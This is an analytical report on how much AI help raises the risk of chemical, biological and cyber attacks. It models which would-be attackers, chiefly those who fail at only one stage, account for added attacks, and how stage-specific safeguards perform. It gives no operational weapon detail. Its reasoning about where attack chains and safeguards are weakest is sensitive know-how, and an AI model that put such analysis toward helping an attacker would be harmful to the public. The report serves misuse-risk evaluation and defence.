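# Near-threshold actors and the risk that AI misuse adds

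## What is misuse uplift, and who is close to succeeding without it?

Misuse uplift is how much an AI system increases a person's chance of causing serious harm, compared with using only the other tools available to them. The term is used mostly in discussing chemical weapons, biological weapons and cybercrime. Chatbots, and the more independent AI agents that developers build from the same models, can explain technical material, write code and help find out why an experiment failed, and some of the people who ask for that help will mean harm. AI companies and government institutes therefore try to estimate how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it, and the companies rely partly on those estimates when they decide how tightly to guard a model.

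The risk that AI help adds depends on who receives it. Someone who lacks every skill and resource an attack needs may learn a great deal from a chatbot and still be nowhere near carrying one out. Near-threshold actors lack just one of these things and may need only a little help. A common argument holds that they would account for most of the attacks AI adds.

### Uplift as a comparison

A model provides uplift only if it helps an attacker more than other available tools would. A chatbot that repeats the contents of a library book provides none to an attacker who has the book. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, measure what a determined user gains from a model beyond open documents, search engines and ordinary software. Draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), likewise covers only the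 additional or novel risk a model introduces. Showing that a model can perform a harmful task therefore does little to establish uplift. Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, treat whether a model can do the task at all and how useful it is to a bad actor compared with other methods as separate questions that need separate tests.

AI developers differ in which "other tools" they compare their models with. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that in May 2025 Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023 and OpenAI with the tools of 2021. If each new model is instead compared with whatever is available at the time, including last year's chatbots, each increase can look small while the total grows. Using a fixed year avoids this problem, but the comparison becomes outdated.

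Misuse uplift can be expressed as a difference or a ratio. Here it means the difference $p_1 - p_0$, where $p_0$ is a person's chance of success with other tools and $p_1$ is the chance with AI as well. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the chance of a successful attack with AI by the baseline chance. Ratios make it easy to compare different tasks, but they are a poor guide to how many attacks to expect. Suppose AI raises one person's chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and another's from 40% to 60%. The ratios are 10 and 1.5, but the differences are 0.0009 and 0.2, so it would take more than two hundred people like the first to add as many expected attacks as one person like the second.

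The ratio breaks down when the baseline is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that AI has made an incapable person capable, and they want it to trigger the highest scrutiny. This is sensible when success is a plain yes or no, but when success is a matter of chance, the flag applies whether the new chance is one in a million or nine in ten.

Organizations use "uplift" differently, so it helps to check which meaning a source intends. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents that the research institute RAND has used the word for any improvement in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI safety institute has used it for help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it, though rarely, for changes between versions of a model.

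### Stages, and what a trial can measure

This report divides an attack into four stages: planning, acquisition of materials and equipment, production, and delivery to the target. End-to-end success means completing all four. NIST notes that harm to the public often requires a whole chain of tasks, and that a model helps with only some of them. A model does not provide physical infrastructure or means of distribution, for example.

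The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how much failure at one stage can limit the harm from an attack. Its members produced the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but they dispersed it badly. The attack killed 14 people; according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the release the cult had originally planned could have killed hundreds and potentially thousands. Whether the attack counts as a success depends on the outcome used to define it. The cult completed every stage needed to kill someone, but it failed at delivery if success means mass death.

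Researchers measure uplift with harmless tasks that resemble parts of an attack. In an uplift trial, they randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ in skill or motivation from those who don't. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes one such trial, run with the non-profit Active Site. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked on basic laboratory tasks of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus, one group with language models and the other with only the internet. There were signs that AI helped with individual steps, but it had no significant effect on finishing all three core tasks, which only 5 to 7% of each group managed, according to Transformer.

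Those three tasks belong to the production stage. Completing all of them would not test a participant's ability in acquisition or delivery, so "end to end" in the trial covers much less than it would in an attack. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for recording success at several points along a procedure. It also argues that uplift is barely defined until the actor, motive and resources are specified. This second point is easy to neglect because a trial produces a number even when nobody has specified them.

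### The near-threshold actor

A near-threshold actor wants to carry out an attack but, without AI, would fail at exactly one stage, by a margin that AI help could close. Each of these three conditions excludes many people.

Requiring motivation excludes nearly everyone with relevant skills. The United States alone produces almost 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, Transformer points out, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Requiring that an actor fail at exactly one stage excludes motivated people who lack several things. The margin condition excludes people whose one missing item is something AI does not provide, such as a controlled material, and people who are too far from passing.

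Whether a person is near the threshold therefore depends on the harm and the AI system. The same person may leave the near-threshold group when the target gets harder, or join it when the next model comes out.

The table illustrates the definition with three hypothetical people, all of them motivated. Each person has a score from 0 to 10 at every stage, and 6 is a pass. The AI system adds two points at planning and two at production, where information and troubleshooting matter most, and nothing at acquisition or delivery. Arrows show the change with AI.

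| | Planning | Acquisition | Production | Delivery | Attack succeeds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 4 → 6 | 2 | 1 → 3 | 3 | no → no |
| Brandt | 7 → 9 | 6 | 5 → 7 | 7 | no → yes |
| Cole | 8 → 10 | 8 | 8 → 10 | 9 | yes → yes |

AI gives each actor four points. Ames fails at every stage without it. With it, he crosses the threshold for planning, but he still has no materials and can't produce or deliver the weapon, so he still fails. Cole would have succeeded without AI. AI changes the outcome only for Brandt, who needed just one of her four points to succeed.

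The result depends on Brandt's scores and on the assumption that the AI system gives modest help at only some stages. If Brandt's weak stage were acquisition, the same help would not change her outcome. If her production score were 3, two extra points would not be enough. If the system added six points at every stage, Ames would pass too, and being near the threshold would no longer separate those who cross it from those who don't.

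### Ladders and gates

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, which Carter Musheno wrote as an intern at the Washington think tank, illustrates much the same idea with gates and ladders. A gate is the point beyond which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. Its height represents difficulty, not how bad the harm would be. Each actor starts with a partly built ladder made of expertise, money, materials, personnel, access and so on. AI adds missing rungs by supplying information, writing code, drawing up plans or troubleshooting failures. The risk depends on the distance that remains, so the same model can mean very different levels of risk in the hands of a novice, a trained expert, an organisation or a state.

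One of Musheno's examples is a study in which non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A feasible protocol brings them a step closer to recovering the virus, but they would still need to get the materials and do the laboratory work.

The ladder picture helps correct the habit of inferring risk directly from a model's test scores, but it omits several things that matter for near-threshold actors. Because a ladder has only one dimension, it implies that a shortage in one place is equivalent to a shortage in another. But an attack fails if any stage fails, and plenty of money does not make up for a botched delivery. The ladder also omits motive, although a virologist who has everything an attack requires but no wish to hurt anyone poses no threat. Reaching the gate makes harm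 feasible but does not make it likely. Most importantly, the picture shows only one actor at a time. The number of added attacks depends on how many people are one rung below the gate and how many are at the bottom, which the picture cannot show.

### The claim

The claim to be tested is that near-threshold actors carry out more than half of the successful attacks that would not have happened without AI help.

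This claim is about attacks, but the table above counted people, so the claim could fail in two ways even if AI help is modest. First, AI could add attacks by people who were already above the threshold. Cole would have carried out one attack anyway, but with AI he might carry out three. This is far easier to imagine in cybercrime than with biological weapons. Second, AI could lead people to attempt attacks they would not otherwise have tried. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which models the cost of AI-enabled cyberattacks, assumes that AI draws new, lower-skilled attackers toward the most demanding kinds of intrusion, where most of them fail. A large enough group of newcomers would still add some successes. Whether near-threshold actors still account for most of the added attacks depends on how many people are at each distance from success and how much closer AI brings them, a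 condition that can be written formally.

Two other claims are often confused with this one. The first, that AI helps novices most, may be right for coding but is not settled for misuse in general. Che, Poveda and colleagues, in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, describe low-skill, opportunistic hackers as the attackers who "stand to gain the most" from AI-assisted coding. But Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* found no strong correlation in its modelled results between an attacker's capability and the ratio of success with AI to success without it.

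The claim about near-threshold actors holds whichever answer is correct. If Ames gains four points at every stage and Brandt gains only one, Ames still fails at production with a score of 5, while Brandt succeeds because her score rises from 5 to 6.

The second is that most would-be attackers are novices. That could be true even if AI leads to hardly any additional attacks by novices. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 motivated novices and 10 near-threshold actors, AI might enable one novice in a thousand to succeed and give half of the near-threshold actors what they were missing. It would then add one attack by a novice and five by near-threshold actors. But the number of novices still matters. With 100,000 novices and the same rates, AI would add 100 attacks by novices and five by near-threshold actors, and the claim that near-threshold actors account for most of the added attacks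 would be false.

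## When does the added risk come mainly from actors who fail at one stage?

Someone who fails at one stage needs AI to fix only that problem, while someone who fails at three needs it to fix all three, which is much less likely. But there may be far more people who fail at three stages. Those who fail at one add more attacks only if their better chance of getting the help they need outweighs any difference in numbers.

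### What a small improvement is worth

Suppose an attack has $K$ stages, and an actor without AI passes stage $j$ with probability $s_j$, whatever happens at the other stages. The chance of end-to-end success is the product of the stage probabilities:

$$p_0 = s_1 \times s_2 \times \cdots \times s_K$$

Suppose AI slightly raises an actor's probability of passing one stage. The overall chance of success rises by that increase times the chance that the actor passes every other stage, which is the product of the other probabilities. If the actor fails at another stage, the help makes no difference.

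Someone who passes planning with probability 0.9, acquisition with 0.5, production with 0.1 and delivery with 0.8 has a 3.6% overall chance of success. Raising the production probability by five percentage points adds 1.8 points to that chance, because this person passes the other three stages 36% of the time. The same increase at planning adds only 0.2 points, because they pass the other three stages 4% of the time.

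Reliability engineers, who work out how likely a system is to function from the reliability of its parts, call this product the Birnbaum importance of a component. *Component Importance*, Rausand's slides for a textbook on system reliability, gives three equivalent definitions. Birnbaum importance is the rate at which the system's reliability changes with the component's. It is also the difference between the system's reliability when the component certainly works and when it has certainly failed. Finally, it is the probability that the component is critical, meaning that its state decides whether the system works. When every part must work, the least reliable part has the highest importance. Lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology compare this to the weakest link in a chain.

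Rausand defines a component's improvement potential as the gain from making that component perfect. It equals the component's Birnbaum importance times its chance of failing. For a stage of an attack, this is the probability that an actor fails at that stage but passes all the others. Adding up the improvement potentials of all the stages gives the proportion of actors who fail at exactly one stage, who are the near-threshold actors. So if AI gives weak help at every stage, the number of added successes is roughly the number of these actors times the chance that AI gets an actor through a stage they would otherwise fail.

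When AI gives stronger help, actors who would otherwise fail at two stages also start to add to the risk. *On the Formalization of Importance Measures using HOL Theorem Proving* (2019) gives the corresponding importance measure for a pair of components. For a chain of stages, it is the probability of passing all the stages other than those two.

Rausand warns that the standard definition of Birnbaum importance assumes independent components. The stages of an attack are unlikely to be independent, since a team with the laboratory skill to pass one stage probably has some of the skill needed for the next. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* therefore defines each probability in its biological model for a given type of actor who has already passed the earlier stages. Multiplying these probabilities gives the exact chance of passing every stage, but they are harder to estimate. Counting people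 by how many stages they fail is a simpler way to work out who supplies the added attacks.

### Ten thousand hypothetical attackers

Let $n_1$ be the number of motivated actors who would fail at exactly one stage without AI, $n_2$ the number who would fail at exactly two, and so on. Suppose AI repairs each failed stage with probability $u$, independently, and never spoils a stage that the actor would have passed. Someone with two failures then succeeds with probability $u^2$, because both repairs have to work. The expected number of added successes is

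$$n_1 u + n_2 u^2 + \cdots + n_K u^K$$

The first term is the contribution of near-threshold actors. It makes up more than half of the total when

$$n_1 > n_2 u + n_3 u^2 + \cdots + n_K u^{K-1}$$

The right-hand side approaches zero as $u$ does, so the claim holds in any population that contains near-threshold actors if the help is weak enough. If $u$ is 1, AI repairs every failure, and the claim holds only if more people fail at exactly one stage than at two or more. The condition doesn't require failures to be independent across stages. If people who are good at one stage tend to be good at the others, the counts change but the formula still applies.

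Suppose 10,000 actors each face four stages and pass each stage with probability 0.1, independently of the others. On average, 1 actor succeeds without AI, 36 fail at one stage, 486 at two, 2,916 at three and 6,561 at all four. If AI turns each failure into a pass with probability 0.05, it adds 1.8 successes among actors who failed at one stage, 1.2 among those who failed at two and 0.4 among those who failed at three or four. Near-threshold actors, who failed at one stage, account for about 53% of the added successes.

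If the probability of repair is 0.2, near-threshold actors add 7.2 successes, four times as many as before. But people who failed at two stages add 19.4, those who failed at three add 23.3, and even those who failed at every stage add 10.5, so near-threshold actors' share of the added successes falls to 12%.

The table compares these cases with narrower help and with a more capable population.

| Chance of passing each stage | Stages AI helps with | Chance of repairing a failed stage | Successes without AI | Successes AI adds | Share from people who failed once |
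|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | All four | 0.05 | 1 | 3.4 | 53% |
| 0.1 | All four | 0.2 | 1 | 60.5 | 12% |
| 0.1 | Two | 0.2 | 1 | 6.8 | 53% |
| 0.1 | One | 0.2 | 1 | 1.8 | 100% |
| 0.7 | All four | 0.2 | 2,401 | 935 | 88% |

So the added risk comes mainly from actors who fail at one stage, unless AI gives strong help at many stages to a population that is far from success. If AI helps at only one stage, everyone it turns into a successful attacker must have failed at that stage alone, however strong the help is. In the more capable population, most of the added risk would come from actors who fail at one stage even if AI gave perfect help at every stage, because 4,116 of the 10,000 actors fail at exactly one stage and only 3,483 fail at more than one.

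In this model, near-threshold actors always benefit most per person. With $u$ at 0.2, AI turns one in five of them into successful attackers, compared with one in 25 of those who fail at two stages. The group that fails at two stages adds more attacks only because it is more than thirteen times as large.

The claim that most added attacks come from near-threshold actors can also become false because the risk has grown. In the first two rows of the table, the population is the same, but the near-threshold share falls from 53% to 12% as the number of added attacks rises from about 3 to about 60. If the claim were true, that would be mildly reassuring about how strong and broad the help is, at least in a weak population, but it wouldn't show whether the total number of added attacks is acceptable.

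The answer also depends on how finely an analyst divides an attack into stages. Someone who fails at two tasks within production counts as failing at one stage if production is one of four stages, but at two if each task is its own stage. Dividing the stages further therefore moves people out of the near-threshold group without changing anything about them. Estimates that use different lists of stages are not comparable until someone matches the lists.

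### A test based on the ratio

Counting failures requires a lot of information, but there is a shortcut for a group of actors who share the same stage probabilities, if both the stages and the repairs are independent. Let $R$ be the group's chance of success with AI divided by its chance without it. With four stages, near-threshold actors supply more than half of the added successes whenever $R$ is below about 4.9. With more stages the limit is lower, but never below about 3.5.

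To see why, suppose AI multiplies the pass rate at stage $j$ by $1 + r_j$. Then

$$R = (1+r_1)(1+r_2)\cdots(1+r_K)$$

When this is multiplied out, the single terms $r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_K$ come from people who failed once. Products of two terms, such as $r_1 r_2$, come from people who failed twice, and so on. The near-threshold share is the sum of the single terms divided by $R - 1$. For a given $R$, that share is smallest when AI helps equally at every stage, so

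$$\text{near-threshold share} \geq \frac{K\,(R^{1/K} - 1)}{R - 1}$$

With four stages, the right-hand side reaches one half when $R$ is about 4.9. The claim can still hold when $R$ is higher, because help at only one stage makes the near-threshold share 100% whatever $R$ is.

The ratio has to be calculated for one group of similar actors. Suppose 1,000 people who always succeed join the 10,000 weak actors in the second row of the table. The ratio for the combined population is only 1.06, but the near-threshold share of the added attacks is still 12%. The overall ratio can be small even when weak actors get broad help, because the population also includes many people who never needed it.

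*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (Walsh, 2024) simulates a biological attack as five steps and multiplies their probabilities together. As stand-ins for those probabilities, it uses the accuracy scores that experts gave to written answers in an OpenAI study, where half of the 100 participants had a chatbot as well as the internet. The overall chance of success was 0.5% without the chatbot and 1.7% with it, a ratio of 3.4. If the gain is spread evenly, each step improves by only about 28%. By the formula above, people who failed at only one step would then account for at least 58% of the increase.

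Walsh calls the scenario theoretical, and the numbers are not estimates of risk. A score of 5 out of 10 for a written answer does not mean that the person who wrote it has a 50% chance of carrying out the step. OpenAI's study also found no statistically significant difference between the groups. Multiplying five uncertain gains compounds the noise along with any real effect, so the product can be large even if the evidence for each gain is weak.

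Analysts do use step-by-step calculations to model cyberattacks, and the results are similarly fragile. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* combines the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the resulting harm, and breaks each attack down into steps. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, one type of intrusion has an overall success probability of about 8%, but varying just two of its steps over plausible ranges gives results ranging from about 5% to about 12%.

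### Uneven help

So far we have assumed that AI is equally likely to repair a failed stage for everyone. In practice, some people will get much more out of a model than others, perhaps because they ask better questions or have found a way around its safeguards.

If one in ten of the 10,000 weak actors from earlier gets a repair probability of 0.5 at every stage and the rest get no help, the average repair probability is still 0.05. But AI now adds about 91 successes instead of 3.4, and the near-threshold share drops from 53% to 2%. This happens because repairs now come in clusters. If AI fixes one of an actor's problems, it will often fix the others too, so having several failures is much less of an obstacle.

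An average measured one stage at a time can't distinguish these two situations. To tell them apart, an experiment would have to follow the same people through several stages and check whether the people AI helped at one stage were also the ones it helped at the next.

Repairs could also cluster because of the AI system. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a study of automation in ordinary jobs, builds on the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of production, in which one badly done task can ruin the whole product. It argues that when a job's steps depend on one another, the share of steps exposed to AI can be a misleading guide to the effect on that job, and that the order of the steps matters too. It predicts that these effects will grow as AI becomes reliable enough to handle longer runs of steps. An attacker whose AI system can complete three connected steps on its own effectively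 gets three repairs at once. The independent-repair formula would badly underestimate how much that helps someone with three failures.

AI can also hinder attackers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that in Anthropic's trials with experts, participants using Claude Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those using its predecessor, though the samples were small. Errors reduce capable actors' chances of success the most, because those chances are highest to begin with. Suppose that, in the population that passes each stage with probability 0.7, AI repairs 20% of failed stages but also spoils 5% of the stages that actors would otherwise have passed. The spoiled stages reduce the net number of added successes from 935 to 362. Capable people are presumably better at spotting bad advice, which would make the reduction smaller, but it is still unsafe to assume that anyone close to success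 can only gain from AI.

### Inability and bad luck

A pass probability of 0.1 can mean either that one person in ten is able to pass the stage and the other nine cannot, however often they try, or that everyone has a one-in-ten chance on each attempt. If everyone tries once, the expected number of successes is the same in both cases.

But if near-threshold actors are identifiable people who lack one thing, they exist only on the first reading. On the second reading, all 10,000 actors are equally capable, and the 36 who failed once were luckier than most of the others. If everyone started again, a different 36 or so would fail once.

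Someone who fails at a stage, turns to AI, tries again and succeeds may have been lucky on the retry rather than helped across a threshold. A person with a 10% chance of passing a stage on each attempt has a 65% chance of passing it at least once in ten attempts without any help. Showing that AI made the difference requires comparing the actor's results with AI to results from the same number of attempts without it.

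In practice, an actor "fails" a stage if they would fail every attempt they could realistically make before running out of money, materials, time or nerve, or being caught by the police. If attempts are easy to repeat, bad luck is not much of an obstacle, and actors fail mainly because they consistently lack the ability. If each attempt is expensive or dangerous, bad luck can stop an attack almost as effectively as a lack of skill.

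The number of attempts can decide whether the claim holds. Suppose the weak actors' failures are purely bad luck, and AI raises their chance of success on each attempt from 10% to 28%, as in the second row of the table. People who would have failed at just one stage without AI then supply 12% of the added successes with one attempt per stage, but 51% with ten. The extra attempts bring the weak actors fairly close to success even without AI.

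AI might also reduce the resources each attempt takes, for instance by diagnosing what went wrong so that the actor doesn't have to start from scratch. The extra attempts this allows would add successes even if the chance of success at each attempt stayed the same. These successes belong in the comparison as long as the actor could not have made the extra attempts without AI.

### The many-hard-steps objection

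Some critics doubt that AI help adds much risk, because a would-be attacker must complete many difficult steps. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, points out that seven steps with a 50% chance each give less than a 1% chance of success. She argues that AI can help with research and planning, but that most of the remaining steps are physical and depend on hands-on skill, equipment and materials. Even if a chatbot helps an unskilled person with some steps, she writes, their overall odds "will remain extremely low".

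Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) make the argument more cautiously in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. Getting information is usually an early step in the chain, so an attack may remain unlikely even if AI makes information much easier to get. They knew of no empirical study linking access to information through a language model to success at the later steps, and they called for analysis of the whole chain. The evidence they surveyed covers models that are now several generations old, but their point about the chain doesn't depend on the model.

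Most of this is consistent with the model above. A novice with a 10% chance of success at each of seven steps has a one in ten million chance of completing them all. If AI makes success at one step certain, the overall chance rises to one in a million, so the novice is still almost certain to fail.

AI could still add many attacks. If Olvera's 50% is read as the proportion of actors able to complete each of the seven steps, then in a hypothetical group of 10,000, about 78 would succeed without AI and about 547 would fail at exactly one step. If AI made one particular step certain, it would double the total by adding 78 successes, all from among the 547. The typical actor's chances would barely change. Olvera accepts that experts are much more likely to succeed in their own specialty, and asks whether AI can help a non-expert make up the difference. For the near-threshold claim, someone who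 can already complete six of the seven steps matters more than the non-expert.

The objection supports that claim. If people who fail at many stages remain very unlikely to succeed, any attacks AI adds will come mostly from people who fail at few. Both arguments rely on AI help staying narrow or weak. With Olvera's figures, help that is broad and strong enough to make three of the seven steps certain raises the chance of success from under 1% to over 6%. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), a paper about an AI model for biology, makes a similar reply to Peppin and colleagues. It cites a model by Sandberg and Nelson in which making several steps easier effectively shortens the chain.

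*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds that AI helps most with the informational stages of a biological attack, while physical barriers and the need for hands-on skill still limit the later ones. It treats this protection as temporary because biological design tools and laboratory automation are beginning to reduce those barriers too. None of the work it cites shows AI carrying out an attack from start to finish. The evidence that the barriers are weakening comes from demonstrations of individual capabilities, which justify watching the later stages but don't show how fast those stages are changing.

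This is also why it matters at which stages researchers measure uplift. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a warning threshold for biological misuse that would count gains at the physical and hands-on stages but not further gains in planning alone. It adds that the estimates needed to apply such a threshold don't yet exist. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* similarly recommends focusing measurement on bottleneck tasks.

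The objection also assumes that there is only one way through each stage, when sometimes there are several. If an actor has two independent routes through a stage, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance of passing is 19%. If this is true of acquisition and delivery for the 10,000 weak actors, the number who succeed without AI rises from 1 to between 3 and 4, and the number who fail at exactly one stage rises from 36 to 96. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that models with only one route per stage understate the risk for this reason, though it leaves open whether the alternatives are good enough substitutes to matter much. Someone who lacks the skill for one route may well lack it for the other.

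### What a safeguard at one stage stops

Similarly, a safeguard at one stage prevents an attack only if the person it stops would have succeeded at every other stage.

The number of people a safeguard stops is a poor measure of the harm it prevents. Suppose AI has raised the weak actors' pass rate to 28% at each stage, so that about 61 of the 10,000 succeed. A new check at acquisition then turns away half of those who would have passed that stage. The check stops 1,400 people but prevents only about 31 attacks, because nearly all of those people would have failed at another stage. In the more capable population, where AI has raised the pass rate from 70% to 76%, the same kind of check stops 3,800 people and prevents about 1,670 attacks.

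CSIS recommends aiming safeguards at the specific barrier that AI is weakening. The product formula gives no reason to prefer that stage, because halving the pass rate at any stage halves the number of successful attacks. A check on materials, for example, can stop someone who has already used a chatbot to solve a production problem. Preferring the weakened barrier requires another reason, such as a safeguard being cheaper or more effective there.

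Alternative routes and repeated attempts both make a check less effective. If there are two independent routes through a stage, each with a 10% chance of success, closing one still leaves the actor a 10% chance. An actor who is stopped at one stage but could pass all the others is still a near-threshold actor. A check that stops such a person nine times out of ten has about a 65% chance of letting them through at least once in ten attempts, if they can keep trying without being arrested.

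## How is capability spread among would-be attackers?

The calculations so far mostly gave everyone in a population the same chance of passing each stage. Real attackers range from one angry person with no training to a state laboratory. A given amount of AI help turns more of them into successful attackers when more are just short of what the attack requires.

### The people just below the threshold

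Take the $N$ motivated actors who can pass every stage except possibly one, and rank them by their ability at that stage. An actor needs ability $t$ to pass. If AI adds $d$ to everyone's ability, the people who cross are those who started between $t - d$ and $t$. When $d$ is small, their number is roughly

$$N \times f(t) \times d$$

Here $f(t)$ is the density at the threshold, or the share of the group per point of ability there. If there are 500 such actors, with 4% of them at each point of ability near the threshold, and AI raises each actor's ability by two points, about 40 cross the threshold.

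The number of actors AI pushes over the threshold depends on how many are just below it, not on the group's average ability. Suppose there are 500 actors, the threshold is 6 out of 10, and AI adds two points to each actor's score. If their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the average is 5 and about 100 of them cross. If half score 1 and half score 9, the average is still 5, but nobody crosses because the first half remain below the threshold and the second half were already above it.

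AI won't help everyone equally, and the value of $d$ that matters is how much it helps people just below the threshold. A model that adds three points for everyone who scores below 2, and nothing for anyone else, would raise scores in a study of beginners but move nobody past 6.

### Heavy tails

The density of actors near the threshold depends on how capability is distributed. One common assumption is a power law, in which most actors have little ability and a few have far more. The share of actors with ability above $x$ is then proportional to $1/x^a$, where a smaller $a$ means a heavier tail, with more very capable actors.

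Under a power law, halving the required ability multiplies the number of capable actors by $2^a$. The number doubles if $a$ is 1 and quadruples if $a$ is 2.

When a population has a thinner tail (a larger $a$), making an attack easier can multiply the number of capable attackers by more, yet add far fewer of them. Suppose there are 10,000 actors whose ability starts at 1, and an attack requires 100. If $a$ is 1, 100 of them are capable, and halving the requirement to 50 adds another 100. If $a$ is 2, only one is capable, and halving the requirement adds three.

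The density formula is also inaccurate for a change as large as halving the requirement. When $a$ is 1, it gives 50 new attackers, half the true number, because the density rises as the threshold falls. For large amounts of help, counting everyone between the old and new thresholds is safer.

If ability follows a power law, halving the threshold multiplies the number of capable actors by the same factor wherever the threshold starts. The exponent and the number of actors capable today are therefore enough to calculate how many more a halving would add, without knowing how many weak actors there are. If ability instead follows a bell curve, a fixed amount of help produces the largest proportional increase for the hardest attacks, though from a tiny base. Lowering the threshold from three standard deviations above the average to two multiplies the capable group by about 17, and lowering it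 from four to three multiplies it by about 43.

Finding out which shape is right would be difficult because the two curves differ most in the far tail, where there are few actors and the successful ones try to stay hidden.

### Many weak actors or a few powerful ones

Weak actors far outnumber powerful ones but succeed much less often. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models biological attacks to find out which group is more likely to carry one out.

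They assume that actors' power follows a power law. An actor has to get through a chain of $K$ independent steps, and the chance of passing each one rises with power along an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

$$p(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\big(g(x - x_0)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the actor's power and $x_0$ is the difficulty of the step, defined as the power at which an actor has an even chance of completing it. The constant $g$ sets how sharply the chance rises around that point. The chance of completing all $K$ steps in the chain is $p(x)^K$, so the expected number of attacks from actors at a given level of power is the number of such actors times $p(x)^K$. As power increases, the number of actors falls and their chance of success rises.

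Sandberg and Nelson found that if an attack did happen, the perpetrator would probably be powerful, even though there are far more weak actors. But as the number of steps in an attack falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source.

A simplified version with only two groups shows why. Suppose there are 10,000 weak actors who pass each step 20% of the time and 10 powerful actors who pass each step 90% of the time. A powerful actor is then 4.5 times as likely to pass each step, and about 1,850 times as likely to pass five in a row. The weak group is only 1,000 times larger, so the powerful group produces more attacks. With four steps the factor falls to about 410, and the weak group produces more.

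The table shows the expected number of successes in each group and how many more there would be if AI made one step certain to succeed, which has the same effect as removing that step.

| Steps | Successes, weak group | Successes, powerful group | Added by AI, weak group | Added by AI, powerful group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 | 7.3 | 320 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 6.6 | 64 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 12.8 | 0.7 |
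| 6 | 0.6 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 4.8 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 4.3 | 0.10 | 0.48 |

When an attack takes five or six steps, the most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, but most of the attacks that AI adds come from the weak group. Powerful actors already pass most steps, so help with one gains them little. Sandberg and Nelson's main result is about who would carry out an attack in a given world, not who would carry out the additional attacks when that world changes.

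The added attacks in the five-step row come from weak actors, but they can still fit the claim about near-threshold actors. Suppose the 20% means that one weak actor in five can do each step. Then the 12.8 added successes all come from people who can do the other four steps but not the one AI fixes. These people are near-threshold actors even though they belong to a weak group. They number only about 13 in 10,000, and anyone who looked only at the group's average would miss them.

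### When one step is harder than the rest

Sandberg and Nelson also considered steps of unequal difficulty and found that the hardest step limits actors most. In their model, an actor has a single level of power that applies to every step, so anyone powerful enough to complete the hardest step can usually complete the others.

If success depends sharply on power and every step requires a power of 60, a near-threshold actor with a power of 59 fails every step. Nobody fails at exactly one step, so AI that fixes only one step doesn't enable anyone else to complete the attack. One-step failures can be common in such a model only if one step is clearly harder than the rest.

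If AI helps with only the hardest step of an attack, the next-hardest step limits how many more people can succeed. For example, if an attack has four steps that require a power of 40, 50, 60 and 100, everyone between 60 and 100 fails only at the hardest step. In the population of 10,000 from before, that is about 67 people if the exponent is 1 and about two if it is 2. If AI lowers the hardest requirement from 100 to 70, about 43 of the 67 can complete the attack. Lowering it to 30 adds the remaining 24 and nobody else, because everyone below 60 still fails at the step that requires 60.

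Capability is spread differently again if one step is far harder than the others. Montague argues in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* that this is true of engineered biological agents that could cause a global catastrophe. Such an agent, he argues, must spread by itself over large areas and be new to defenders. How a new organism spreads depends mostly on the environment it enters, so its developers can't predict this from its design. They would have to test it under realistic conditions and repeat the tests after every redesign. Montague estimates that this testing is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times as hard as the earlier steps. He concludes that well-resourced actors who intend harm could manage it, but lone individuals and very small groups could not.

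Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says argued that weak actors together represent most of the danger from misused biotechnology. In their abstract, they conclude nearly the opposite, that the likely perpetrator is powerful and that weak actors become the more likely source only as the number of steps falls. Montague more plausibly credits them with warning that one very hard step could change which actors matter, which fits their result on unequal steps. He and they mostly agree on who would be behind a catastrophic attack, but differ over whether biotechnology is eroding the protection that a long chain of steps provides. Montague thinks it can't erode that protection much, because it hardly affects the step that matters most.

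He extends this to AI, arguing that testing is limited by how much real-world data anyone can collect, and that more intelligence does not supply missing data. In the density formula, this would mean that $d$ is close to zero at testing, the only step that matters.

If he is right, counting the people who fail at only one step would be badly misleading. There might be many people who could do every other step, but none would be near the threshold, because AI could not get them past that step.

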